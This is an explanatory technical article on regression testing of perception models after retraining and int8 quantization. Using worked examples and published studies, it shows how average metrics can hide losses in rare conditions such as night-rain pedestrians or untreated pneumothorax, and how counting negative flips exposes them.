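# Regression testing of vision models after retraining and int8 quantization: detecting losses in rare, safety-critical conditions

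## What changes when a perception model is updated, and what a regression test compares

Regression testing of a vision model compares a new version with the one in use to find out whether the new version has lost any ability the old one had. The practice comes from software engineering, where teams rerun their old tests after each change to a program. Developers of perception models, the neural networks that identify what is in camera frames or medical scans, particularly need it because they replace these models often. A new version can match or beat the old one's average score but do worse on the few images that matter most, such as those showing a pedestrian at night in rain or a disease that one patient in a thousand has.

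The version now in use is the *reference model*, and the version that its developers propose to release is the *candidate model*. A *regression* is a loss of performance that the update introduces. (The statistical method of the same name has nothing to do with it.)

### Two models

A pedestrian detector in a car takes a camera frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "pedestrian", and a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the network's output supports that detection. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (Karjol and Hanna, 2026) describes a detector of this kind for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It was trained on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images in which annotators marked ten classes of object.

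A chest X-ray classifier takes a whole image and returns one score per finding. One patient can have several conditions at once, so the classifier treats each as a separate yes-or-no question. The Thai system in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) covers nine conditions, including tuberculosis, lung nodules and pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). Its developers tested it on 19,871 images that radiologists had verified.

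### Recall, precision and the operating point

Someone must choose a *score threshold*, and the system acts on detections that score above it and drops the rest. Suppose a test set holds 100 pedestrians, and at a threshold of 0.5 the detector returns 90 boxes, 80 of them on real pedestrians. *Recall*, the share of real pedestrians that the model finds, is 80/100 = 0.80. *Precision*, the share of its boxes that are right, is 80/90 = 0.89. Raising the threshold to 0.7 might leave 65 boxes, 62 of them right. Precision would then rise to 0.95 and recall would fall to 0.62, although the network is the same.

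Medicine calls recall *sensitivity*, and the two names cause confusion. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) cites an analysis of 138 biomedical imaging competitions, three of which had unknowingly ranked their entrants on two versions of one metric. Medical papers usually pair sensitivity with *specificity*, the share of healthy cases that the model correctly does not flag. For a rare disease, both can be high even when more than half of the model's alarms are false. If 100 of 10,000 X-rays show pneumothorax, and a classifier flags 94 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, its sensitivity is 94% and its specificity is 99%, but 99 of its 193 alarms are false.

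The threshold at which the deployed system acts is its *operating point*, and it determines how often the system misses a target and how often it raises a false alarm. There is no single right way to choose it. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), which presents a classifier for 14 chest findings, treats a universal threshold of 0.5 as a poor fit for rare classes and gives each finding its own. The chosen value is the one between 0.1 and 0.9, among those tried, with the highest average of sensitivity and specificity on a validation set (images kept apart from training). Thresholds chosen by a similar criterion in *QureRadEmbed* (2026), another chest X-ray model, range from 0.645 for degenerative changes (19,647 cases) to 0.0066 for demineralization (165 cases).

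In the same results, compression fractures (187 cases) have a threshold of 0.0125. Sensitivity at that threshold is 0.952 and specificity is 0.964, but the reported F1, which combines precision and recall, is only 0.049. This implies a precision of about 2.5%, meaning that roughly one in forty flags is a real fracture. The developers picked these thresholds on the test images themselves, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

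A threshold chosen for one model's scores may not suit the updated model. If the candidate's scores are lower across the board, using the reference model's threshold produces more misses. Testers have to decide before the comparison whether the candidate keeps the old threshold or gets a new one, and they have to choose any new threshold on data not used in the test.

### When a box counts as correct

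A classifier's answer either matches the radiologist's label or does not, but a detector's box almost never matches the annotator's box exactly, so detection needs a rule for what counts as a hit. The usual rule uses *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together. If the annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right, the shared area is 30 × 100 = 3,000, the combined area is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, and IoU is 0.6. This is a hit at the usual cutoff of 0.5, but at a stricter cutoff of 0.75 it counts as both a false alarm and a missed pedestrian.

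The same error in pixels lowers IoU more for small objects. A shift of 3 pixels leaves the large box with an IoU of 0.86, but it reduces the IoU of a distant pedestrian 8 pixels wide and 20 high to 0.45, which counts as a miss.

### Scores that cover every threshold

Because recall and precision move with the threshold, researchers like to report a number that covers all thresholds at once. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, set out the standard recipe for detectors: collect the boxes with their scores, apply a threshold, decide hits by IoU, compute recall and precision, then repeat for other thresholds and plot precision against recall. The area under that curve is the *average precision* (AP). Here is a test set with four pedestrians, on which the detector returns five boxes:

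| Box score | Correct? | Recall down to this score | Precision down to this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | yes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Each pedestrian the model finds raises recall by 0.25, and this gain is multiplied by the precision at that point. The model never finds the fourth pedestrian, which adds nothing to AP. So AP = 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.688.

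Scoring programs measure this area in different ways. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) describes the older convention of the PASCAL VOC detection challenge, which averages precision at eleven evenly spaced recall levels. If each level takes the best precision available at that recall or higher, the five boxes score 0.682. COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, uses 101 levels, and the same boxes score 0.691. A comparison between two models therefore means little unless the same program scored both.

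*Mean average precision*, or mAP, is the mean of AP over the object classes. If AP is 0.80 for cars, 0.60 for pedestrians and 0.40 for bicycles, mAP is 0.60. Many papers also average over IoU cutoffs. COCO's default is ten cutoffs from 0.50 to 0.95, according to the documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Karjol and Hanna report both versions, as mAP50 (cutoff 0.5 only) and mAP50-95.

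The counterpart for classifiers is the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC, or AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate among healthy cases as the threshold moves. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For example, if two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the diseased image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

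Halving every score preserves the order, so AUC is still 0.83. But at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier goes from detecting one of the two diseased patients to detecting neither. Because AUC measures ranking, it does not reflect a loss caused by shifted scores at a fixed operating point.

*Metrics reloaded* (2022) explains that AP, unlike AUC, leaves out true negatives, the healthy cases correctly classified as negative. When there are very many of them, AUC hardly responds to small changes on the rare positive class, which is one reason to prefer AP in such cases.

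### Retraining

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs at each layer. The larger of Karjol and Hanna's detectors has 43.7 million weights and the smaller has 11.2 million. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the errors on labelled images.

Retraining fits the model's weights again. The developers may have new images, corrected labels or an extra class of object, or they may repeat the run from a new random start. *RobOT* (2021), a work on testing deep-learning systems, contrasts this with ordinary software, where an engineer patches each bug that a test exposes. A detector that misses cyclists in fog has no single faulty line of code to patch, so the team adds images of cyclists in fog and trains again. Every weight can change, including those the detector relies on to find pedestrians in daylight. Random starting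 values and a random order of images add further variation, and the 2023 work on metric pitfalls warns that a network's results can vary even with fixed random seeds.

A retrained network can also memorize its retraining images. If the images of cyclists in fog that exposed the weakness are in both the training data and the test, a better score on them may only reflect memorization. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) therefore calls for retesting on failure cases that were not used in retraining.

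### Int8 quantization

The other common update keeps the trained network but changes the number format it uses. Networks usually train in 32-bit floating point. *Int8 quantization* stores and processes their numbers as 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) puts the saving at a factor of 4 in memory and 16 in the computation needed for matrix multiplication. These savings make the conversion routine for cheap, low-power hardware in cars and other devices.

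The conversion of a real number x to an integer q is

q = clip(round(x/s) + z, 0, 255)

Here s is the *scale*, the distance between two neighbouring values on the integer grid, and z is the *zero-point*, the integer that represents zero. "Clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 255 with 255. Computing s × (q − z) recovers an approximation of the real number. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) notes that z has to be an integer so that zero converts without error, since networks routinely pad the borders of images with zeros.

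Suppose the numbers at some layer run from −1.0 to 4.1. Dividing that range into 255 steps gives s = 5.1/255 = 0.02, and z = 50.

- **Rounding error.** For x = 1.254, x/s is 62.7, which rounds to 63, so q = 113. Converting back gives 63 × 0.02 = 1.26. The error is 0.006, and with this scale rounding can never cost more than 0.01 within the range.
- **Clipping error.** For x = 6.0, x/s is 300 and q would be 350. The largest integer available is 255, which converts back to 4.1. The error is 1.9, and it has no upper limit: a value of 60 would also come back as 4.1.

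A wider range reduces clipping but rounds the other values more coarsely, so every choice of s trades clipping error against rounding error. If the range runs from −1.0 to 9.2, s doubles to 0.04 and z becomes 25. The value 6.0 is now preserved exactly, but 1.254 comes back as 1.24, an error of 0.014.

Who chooses the range? For the weights the answer is easy, because they are all known when the conversion happens. The *activations*, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way from image to answer, depend on the image. Engineers therefore run a sample of images through the network and record what values occur. These images are the *range-setting data*. (Engineers say "calibration set", a name that invites confusion with confidence calibration, the question of whether a score of 0.8 is right 80% of the time.)

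According to Nagel and colleagues, 500 to 1,000 unlabeled images are usually enough for the sample, and Karjol and Hanna used 1,024. The simplest method sets the range from the smallest and largest recorded values, so nothing in the sample is clipped, but one extreme value makes the grid coarser for all the others. A common alternative picks the range that minimizes the mean squared error between the original and converted numbers, allowing some clipping in exchange for a finer grid. Both methods base s on the sample images, so an image unlike any of them can produce activations outside the range, which the conversion clips.

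Everything described so far is *post-training quantization*, which sets the ranges for a finished network and then converts it. In the static form, the ranges stay fixed after that. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) explain in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* that in the dynamic form, the software recalculates activation ranges while the model runs, which takes extra time.

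*Quantization-aware training* includes rounding and clipping in the training process so that the weights adapt to them. It needs labelled data and a further training run. Training relies on gradients, but the gradient of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. The usual solution is to round in the forward pass and treat the gradient of the rounding as 1 in the backward pass. A candidate produced this way has been both retrained and quantized, so its weights have changed and its numbers are less precise.

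### What a regression test compares

A regression test of a perception model runs the reference and candidate versions on the same frozen set of cases and compares their results using rules fixed in advance.

The labels, image preprocessing, IoU cutoff and scoring program must be frozen along with the images, or a change in one of them will look like a change in the model. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) treat the test program as part of the system under test and give each variant of it its own version number. They note that a fault in how the program samples video frames or averages losses can produce a wrong score that looks normal, without causing a crash. The frozen cases must also be absent from the retraining data and, for an int8 candidate, from the range-setting data. Karjol and Hanna drew their 1,024 images from a part of BDD100K that they used for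 neither training nor evaluation.

The hardware can also affect an int8 model's output. Int8 chips add up products exactly, in 32-bit integers, and then rescale the sums to 8 bits. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, identifies that rescaling as the step where implementations are free to differ. Testing the converted model on the chip that will run it is therefore better than simulating it on a desktop machine. The definition of regression testing in the software-testing standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, reproduced in imbus' *regression testing* entry, covers modifications to the item under test "or to its operational environment". The ISO technical specification *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) gives guidance on applying that family of standards to AI systems.

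Regression testing fits perception models imperfectly. In most tests of ordinary software, an output is right or wrong, a test that passed before should pass again, and one new failure is enough reason to look for a bug. Engineers can also trace which parts of a program a change could affect. NASA's *SWE-191*, a handbook page on regression testing, recommends this analysis for choosing which tests to repeat. It also warns that fixes often introduce new errors, and for safety-critical code it requires teams to repeat all the safety tests even after seemingly minor changes. Still, a fix to one module usually doesn't change unrelated results.

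Retraining can affect every part of a network, so any output may change and no test can safely be skipped. Developers can't require zero failures, because the reference model misses pedestrians too. Some cases will go from wrong to right, and others will go from right to wrong, which are called *negative flips*. Huo and colleagues treat a newly failing case as a signal to inspect rather than proof of a fault. Developers need to decide how much loss is tolerable, and where, and write this down as release criteria before they look at the results. With ten object classes, several metrics and dozens of weather and lighting conditions, almost any candidate will look better than the reference somewhere.

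### Slices and rare conditions

To show where performance changed, a regression test divides the test set into slices. A *slice* is the subset of test data that meets a stated condition. The condition may concern the scene (night, rain), the object (its size), the patient or the diagnosis. PyTorch's scoring tool, for example, can restrict a test to small, medium or large objects. Slices can overlap, and their conditions can be combined. Adding rain to the slice of pedestrians at night, for example, gives a narrower slice.

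Any metric can be computed within a slice, but metrics that depend on a decision threshold can use either one threshold for all slices or a separate threshold for each. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) groups patients by how probable a finding was before anyone considered the image, and reports sensitivity at 95% specificity both ways. If the deployed system has a single threshold, the single-threshold figure is the one that describes how it will perform for patients.

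A *rare condition* is one whose slice holds only a small share of the data. BDD100K contains about 714,000 cars, 91,000 pedestrians, 7,000 bicycles and 3,000 motorcycles, or about 240 cars for every motorcycle. Rarity in a dataset may not match rarity in the world, since a dataset recorded mostly by day will have few night scenes however many people drive at night. The chest X-ray results in *QureRadEmbed* include 19,941 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease but only 101 of empyema, an infection in the space around the lung. Another label has just 24 cases and a sensitivity of 0.917, meaning that the model found 22 of them. One more miss would lower the sensitivity by about four percentage points.

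## Why average accuracy can rise while a rare condition gets worse

A model's overall recall is an average of its recalls on the slices, in which each slice counts in proportion to its share of the test set. If the slices do not overlap, and slice k holds a share wₖ of the real objects and has recall rₖ, then

overall recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

When a rare condition makes up a small share of the test set, its recall can fall sharply while average accuracy barely changes, and a small gain on other images is enough to offset the effect on the average.

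Take an invented test set of 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of whom appear at night in rain:

| Slice | Pedestrians | Reference finds | Candidate finds | Reference recall | Candidate recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night in rain | 200 | 160 | 130 | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| All others | 9,800 | 8,820 | 9,016 | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,980 | 9,146 | 89.8% | 91.5% |

Overall recall rises from 89.8% to 91.5%, and total misses fall from 1,020 to 854, even though misses at night in rain rise from 40 to 70. Recall in night rain falls by 15 points but has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, while recall in all other conditions rises by 2 points and has a weight of 0.98. The net gain is therefore 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 15 = 1.66 points.

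Pedestrians at night in rain make up only 2% of the total, so a one-point gain in recall on the other 98% cancels a 49-point loss on them. The candidate could miss all 200 of them and still have an overall recall of 90.2%, which is better than the reference model's. It would therefore pass a rule that overall recall must not fall, however badly it did at night in rain.

The weights depend on how the test set was assembled. If pedestrians at night in rain made up half of it and recall in each slice were unchanged, the reference would score 85.0% and the candidate 78.5%. The two models tie when that slice makes up 2/17 of the test set, or about 12%, and the candidate scores higher only below that share.

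Overall precision is more complicated because it weights each slice by its share of the boxes the model returns, and the update can change those shares. Suppose the reference returns 900 boxes by day with a precision of 0.90 and 100 at night with a precision of 0.50, so its overall precision is 0.86. The candidate returns 900 by day at 0.91 and 300 at night at 0.55. It is more precise in both slices, but its overall precision falls to 0.82 because a larger share of its boxes are from night, where precision is lower.

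### Which rare things mAP protects

Mean average precision (mAP) gives every class the same weight, however few examples the class has. BDD100K has about 240 cars for every motorcycle, but cars and motorcycles each count for a tenth of mAP because the dataset has ten classes. If average precision for motorcycles drops from 0.40 to 0.30 and nothing else changes, mAP drops by 0.01, which developers will notice if they compare models to the third decimal place.

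A rare condition within a class gets no such protection. Pedestrian AP combines pedestrian boxes from all lighting and weather conditions in one ranking, so each condition again counts roughly in proportion to its share. In the example, the loss at night in rain lowers pedestrian recall by 0.3 points. Averaging over ten classes reduces the effect to about 0.03 points of mAP, though this is a rough figure because AP also depends on precision. The gain on the other 9,800 pedestrians is several times larger, so mAP would probably rise.

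mAP can show that an update has made a model worse at detecting motorcycles, but it is poor at showing that the model has become worse at detecting pedestrians in the rain, and averaging over more classes makes such a loss even harder to see.

### Hidden stratification in medical images

A driving dataset may record the weather and time of day, but medical datasets often label only the diagnosis, and one diagnosis can cover several conditions that look different and carry different risks. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues named this problem *hidden stratification*, meaning that the data contain unrecognized subsets that may affect model performance and patient outcomes. They measured it in three ways and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

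One way, *schema completion*, is to decide in advance what the subsets are and have an expert label them in the test data. The group did this for a hip fracture detector trained on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The detector had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. But when a radiologist sorted the fractures by location and appearance, sensitivity was 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% for the 38 classed as subtle. The group also tested a model on MURA, a public set of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The low score for joint disease was partly due to the labels, which marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal.

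Schema completion only covers subsets that somebody has thought of. In *error auditing*, an expert instead looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. A radiologist who audited a widely copied classifier for the CXR14 collection (112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients) noticed that many of the missed cases of pneumothorax had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the patients without one are those not yet treated, and untreated pneumothorax can kill. AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for the cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, the overall AUC mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

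The last method used an algorithm to search for subsets. On CXR14, simple clustering of the network's internal activations separated images with drains from those without. Drains appeared in 84% of images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. On MURA, the same method separated almost nothing.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined single models, not updates, but retraining could make a classifier rely more on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. Its overall AUC could then rise even as it missed more untreated patients, who have no drain, and a comparison of overall AUCs would favour the retrained model.

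*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) called for separate evaluation on relevant subsets and noted that this requires metadata identifying them. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) considered several patient and image characteristics together because they are related. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, made a missed finding more likely even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Density and race were not significantly associated with misses, although density did affect false alarms. A review of cancer pathology, *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026), still puts dataset bias and hidden stratification first among AI's shortcomings.

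Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, reported larger gaps. They grouped test images automatically and compared these groups with ones defined by recorded metadata. For a classifier of enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, accuracy was below 60% in some of the discovered groups and around 90% in most. None of the 20 recorded attributes identified a group with accuracy that low. In a skin-lesion dataset, they found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which accuracy was only 5%. At least 684 of the roughly 700 errors in this group must have been false alarms, because it contained so few malignant lesions. The method also forms its groups partly from the model's own predictions, which makes extreme groups more likely. The results are therefore good evidence that metadata miss large differences in performance, but weaker evidence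 that those differences are dangerous.

### Why retraining moves errors about

The weighted average also applies to training, which reduces the network's average error over the training images. Each condition therefore influences the network roughly in proportion to its share of those images. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 training images show night rain, and the developers add 100,000 new images, all taken by day. The number of night-rain images stays the same, but their share falls from 2% to 1%, which roughly halves their influence. Where reducing error by day increases error in night rain, training now favours daytime accuracy more than it did before.

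Such trade-offs exist when the training data contain a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that accompanies the right answer in most images but has no real connection to it. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied cases such as a dataset in which most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. A network can do well on most images by recognizing the background, but it then gets the outdoor cats wrong. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets, with 90% of the data from a majority group and 10% from a minority, so that ordinary test accuracy was 0.9 times majority accuracy plus 0.1 times minority accuracy. When they plotted one group's accuracy against the other's, the models lay along a curve. In some regimes with spurious correlations, better accuracy on the majority consistently came with worse accuracy on the minority. The curve was flatter in datasets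 where the minority was merely rare, which suggests that rarity alone does less harm than rarity combined with a spurious correlation.

#### Forgetting

Developers often retrain a model by continuing to train its existing weights on new images, which takes much less computation than starting from scratch. If the new images contain no daylight scenes, no training step corrects for damage to daylight detection, and the network can lose what it had learned. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. The usual precaution is *rehearsal*, which means mixing some of the old training images in with the new ones.

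In *A Scenario-Based Functional Testing Approach to Improving DNN Performance*, Zhu, Tran and colleagues at Oxford Brookes University used rehearsal on the perception model of an autonomous racing car, which detects the yellow, blue and orange cones that mark the track. Their initial detector had an mAP of 90.1% on 100 test images. Its mistakes suggested trouble with poor light and weather, so they used image-editing software to make seven altered copies of each test image, simulating brightness, darkness, flare, rain, fog, water on the lens and motion blur. The detector's mAP on these 700 images was 87.9%.

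They then retrained the model on altered versions of 10% of its original training images, plus another 10% unaltered as rehearsal, and tested every condition again to check for side effects:

| Condition | Change in mAP (points) |
|---|---|
| Bright | +6.74 |
| Fog | +1.97 |
| Rain | +1.86 |
| Flare | +1.39 |
| Dark | +0.63 |
| Water on the lens | −0.28 |
| Speed | −1.01 |
| All seven | +1.61 |

The overall gain is the plain average of the seven rows, and bright images account for about 60% of it. The two conditions that got worse were both targets of the retraining, so forgetting is not an obvious explanation. Both involve blurred images, which may be a better clue. It's also possible that neither condition really got worse, because the original test images contain only 520 cones and a change of one point or less could easily be chance. The study is more useful as a demonstration of the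 procedure than as a measurement of how much accuracy retraining loses. It also can't show that rehearsal prevented forgetting, because the team did not retrain a version without the old images.

Zhu and colleagues examined the remaining errors and found that the retrained model detected orange cones poorly. Only 65 of the 4,738 cones in the training data were orange. Because orange cones are a separate class, the per-class scores showed this weakness, whereas the losses on speed and water appeared only because the team had split the results by condition. They recoloured blue cones to make more orange ones and retrained again, and mAP for orange cones rose from 50.1% to 65.8%.

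#### Underspecification

Performance on a rare condition can change even if the developers retrain from scratch on the same data. A training pipeline is *underspecified* when it can produce many different models that do equally well on the ordinary test. Arbitrary details, such as the random starting weights, then determine which model it produces.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting point. They tested each version on ordinary ImageNet images and on *stress tests*, sets of images chosen to probe a particular ability. Accuracy on ordinary images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across the 50 versions. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily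 pixelated images and 0.7 on images with motion blur. A much larger model, first trained on 300 million other images, had the same problem, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 on low-contrast ones.

Even on ordinary test images, two versions of the smaller model gave different answers for 16% of the images on average. They made nearly the same number of errors, but some of the errors were on different images.

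The group repeated the exercise with two medical systems, one of which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions of it, which differed only in the random start of their final training stage, performed alike on images from the camera types in the training data. Their AUCs varied more on a camera type that none of them had seen, and the increase was larger than the smaller sample (287 images against 3,712) would explain (p = 0.007). Two of the versions also differed markedly on the new camera type in how well their scores matched the actual frequency of disease, though they had been similar in this respect on all the familiar ones.

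The evidence is weaker for the other system, which classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy varied more across the ten versions within some skin types than it did overall. D'Amour and colleagues checked whether accuracy on random subsets of the same size would vary as much. For three of the four skin types they tested, it did. For type IV, with 798 images, accuracy on random subsets probably varied less (p = 0.03), but one result at that level out of four is weak support, and they call the analysis exploratory.

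Because of underspecification, a pipeline that produced a reference model that works well at night in rain may not do so again. A loss due to a spurious correlation should recur each time the developers retrain, whereas a loss due to underspecification may disappear with a new random start. Training several candidates and comparing them on night-rain images can help distinguish these causes.

### The case for trusting the average

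*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides a serious argument against expecting average accuracy and accuracy in rare conditions to move in opposite directions. The study trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and measured each model's accuracy on images like those in its training set and on images that differed in some way. The two accuracies often lay almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against each other on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%, and models that did better on the familiar images also did better on the unfamiliar ones.

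The fits are tight. For small photographs with artificial fog, R² was 0.990 across 790 models, meaning that the line accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy. With changed brightness it was 0.940. For satellite images, Miller and colleagues measured accuracy in whichever region of the world a model did worst, using images from later years than the training data, and R² was still 0.984. In several of these tests, changing the settings, the length of training or the amount of training data, as developers do when they retrain, moved models along the line but not off it. If all conditions behaved this way, a team could choose the model with the best average accuracy and expect it to do best in each condition too.

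Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions to the linear trend. With one kind of random noise added to the photographs, R² was 0.44. On Camelyon17, a set of breast cancer tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals had between about 50% (chance level) and 95% accuracy on slides from a new hospital. Miller and colleagues recommend choosing models by average accuracy only where the linear trend holds, and they say researchers should not work only on ordinary accuracy.

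Others have since found cases in which the line slopes downward. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to Camelyon17. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, each with ten random starts and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. In nearly every group of models that shared a pretrained network, higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals went with lower accuracy on the new one, mainly because of differences in training length. The differences in familiar accuracy were small. When the researchers plotted all ten networks together and kept only models with the same length of training, the downward trend disappeared. They also found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five other datasets. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed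 theoretically that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the correlation.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argued that the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data can be a product of averaging. They trained 1,800 models to detect any abnormality in chest X-rays from four public collections, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across models, the correlation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was +0.86. They then searched for a large subset of the unfamiliar images with the lowest possible correlation, and found one of 55,000 images (77% of the total) where it was −0.60. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) and on those with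 an enlarged heart or central chest.

A search for a negative correlation is apt to find one, so the group tested the result on models that had played no part in the search. It held up even when those models had a different kind of architecture. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the search had not simply collected hard cases. However, the size of the effect varies greatly. In a set of drawings and photographs, the subset with a clearly negative correlation was only 6% of the images. General vision-language models with no training for the task showed a correlation of +0.94 on the selected X-rays, though the images may have been in their training data.

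News coverage put the finding more strongly. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A correlation of −0.60 across 1,800 models is a tendency with many exceptions. In their preprint, the researchers write that the line is "often" an artifact of aggregation, while the abstract published at NeurIPS has the milder "can be", which fits the results better. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), a related paper also led by Salaudeen, argues that benchmarks that show the line lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test.

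### From many models to one update

Even if the line holds for the condition in question, it is less informative about a single update than an R² of 0.99 suggests. R² compares the scatter around the line with the spread of the whole collection, and the 790 models in the collection range from very bad to very good.

Suppose accuracy in fog has a standard deviation of 15 points across the collection. With an R² of 0.99, the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.01 = 1.5 points. If two models deviate from the line independently, the difference between their deviations has a standard deviation of about 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points. Assume also that the deviations follow a bell curve and that a one-point gain on ordinary images predicts a one-point gain in fog. An update that raises ordinary accuracy by 5 points then has about a 1% chance of lowering accuracy in fog, and an update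 that raises it by half a point has about a 41% chance. A reference and a candidate from the same pipeline may deviate in the same direction, which would lower the 41% figure, but a half-point gain is still weak evidence about fog.

Miller and colleagues' formal conjecture also allows each model to lie up to one percentage point off the line, so an update could gain half a point on ordinary images, lose 1.5 points on the shifted ones and still satisfy the conjecture.

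This also resolves an apparent conflict with D'Amour and colleagues, who found that within one pipeline, ordinary accuracy barely predicted accuracy on corrupted images. For every corruption they tested, the confidence interval for the correlation included zero. Their 50 versions differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point on ordinary images, so a linear trend would predict almost no difference on corrupted images, and the variation that remained was scatter around that trend. Most updates to a mature model are closer to this situation than to a choice among thousands of assorted models.

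The scatter is too small to explain the loss in the running example. If pedestrians at night in rain behaved like photographs in artificial fog, a candidate that gained 1.7 points overall would be extremely unlikely to lose 15 in that slice. The line is a fair reason to expect large improvements to carry over to most conditions, but some conditions do not follow it, and the only way to find out whether night rain is one of them is to measure models at night in rain. A team that has measured both the reference and the candidate there can compare them directly, without relying on the line.

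Teney and colleagues report one explanation for the line, from Mania and Sra, which depends on two conditions. Images must be about as likely to occur in the shifted data as in the familiar data, and a weaker model must seldom be right about an image that a stronger one gets wrong. If the reference is the weaker model and the candidate the stronger, an image that only the reference gets right is a negative flip. Developers who have both models and a labelled test set can also count these flips directly.

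## Counting the cases that the new model newly gets wrong

When a team runs the reference and the candidate on the same labelled cases, each case has one of four outcomes. For the 10,000 pedestrians in the running example, the counts might be:

| | Candidate finds | Candidate misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference finds** | 8,646 | 334 |
| **Reference misses** | 500 | 520 |

The 334 pedestrians that only the reference finds are *negative flips*, and the 500 that only the candidate finds are *positive flips*. The *negative flip rate* is the number of negative flips divided by the number of all cases, here 334/10,000 = 3.3%. Cases that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out when one total is subtracted from the other, so

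change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

In the example this is 5.00 − 3.34 = 1.66 points, the same gain in recall as before. There can be many flips between two models with equal accuracy. If each model finds 90% of pedestrians, they may find exactly the same ones, or each may miss a different 10%, which gives a negative flip rate of 10%.

Splitting the counts by slice shows where the losses are:

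| Slice | Both find | Negative flips | Positive flips | Both miss | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night in rain (200) | 120 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20.0% |
| All others (9,800) | 8,526 | 294 | 490 | 490 | 3.0% |

The overall negative flip rate of 3.3% is a weighted average, so it hides the 20% rate for pedestrians at night in rain, just as overall recall hides the 15-point drop. But the list of flips can help even if nobody has defined that slice yet. Pedestrians at night in rain are 2% of the test set and 12% of the negative flips, so an engineer who looks through all 334 flips has a good chance of noticing the pattern.

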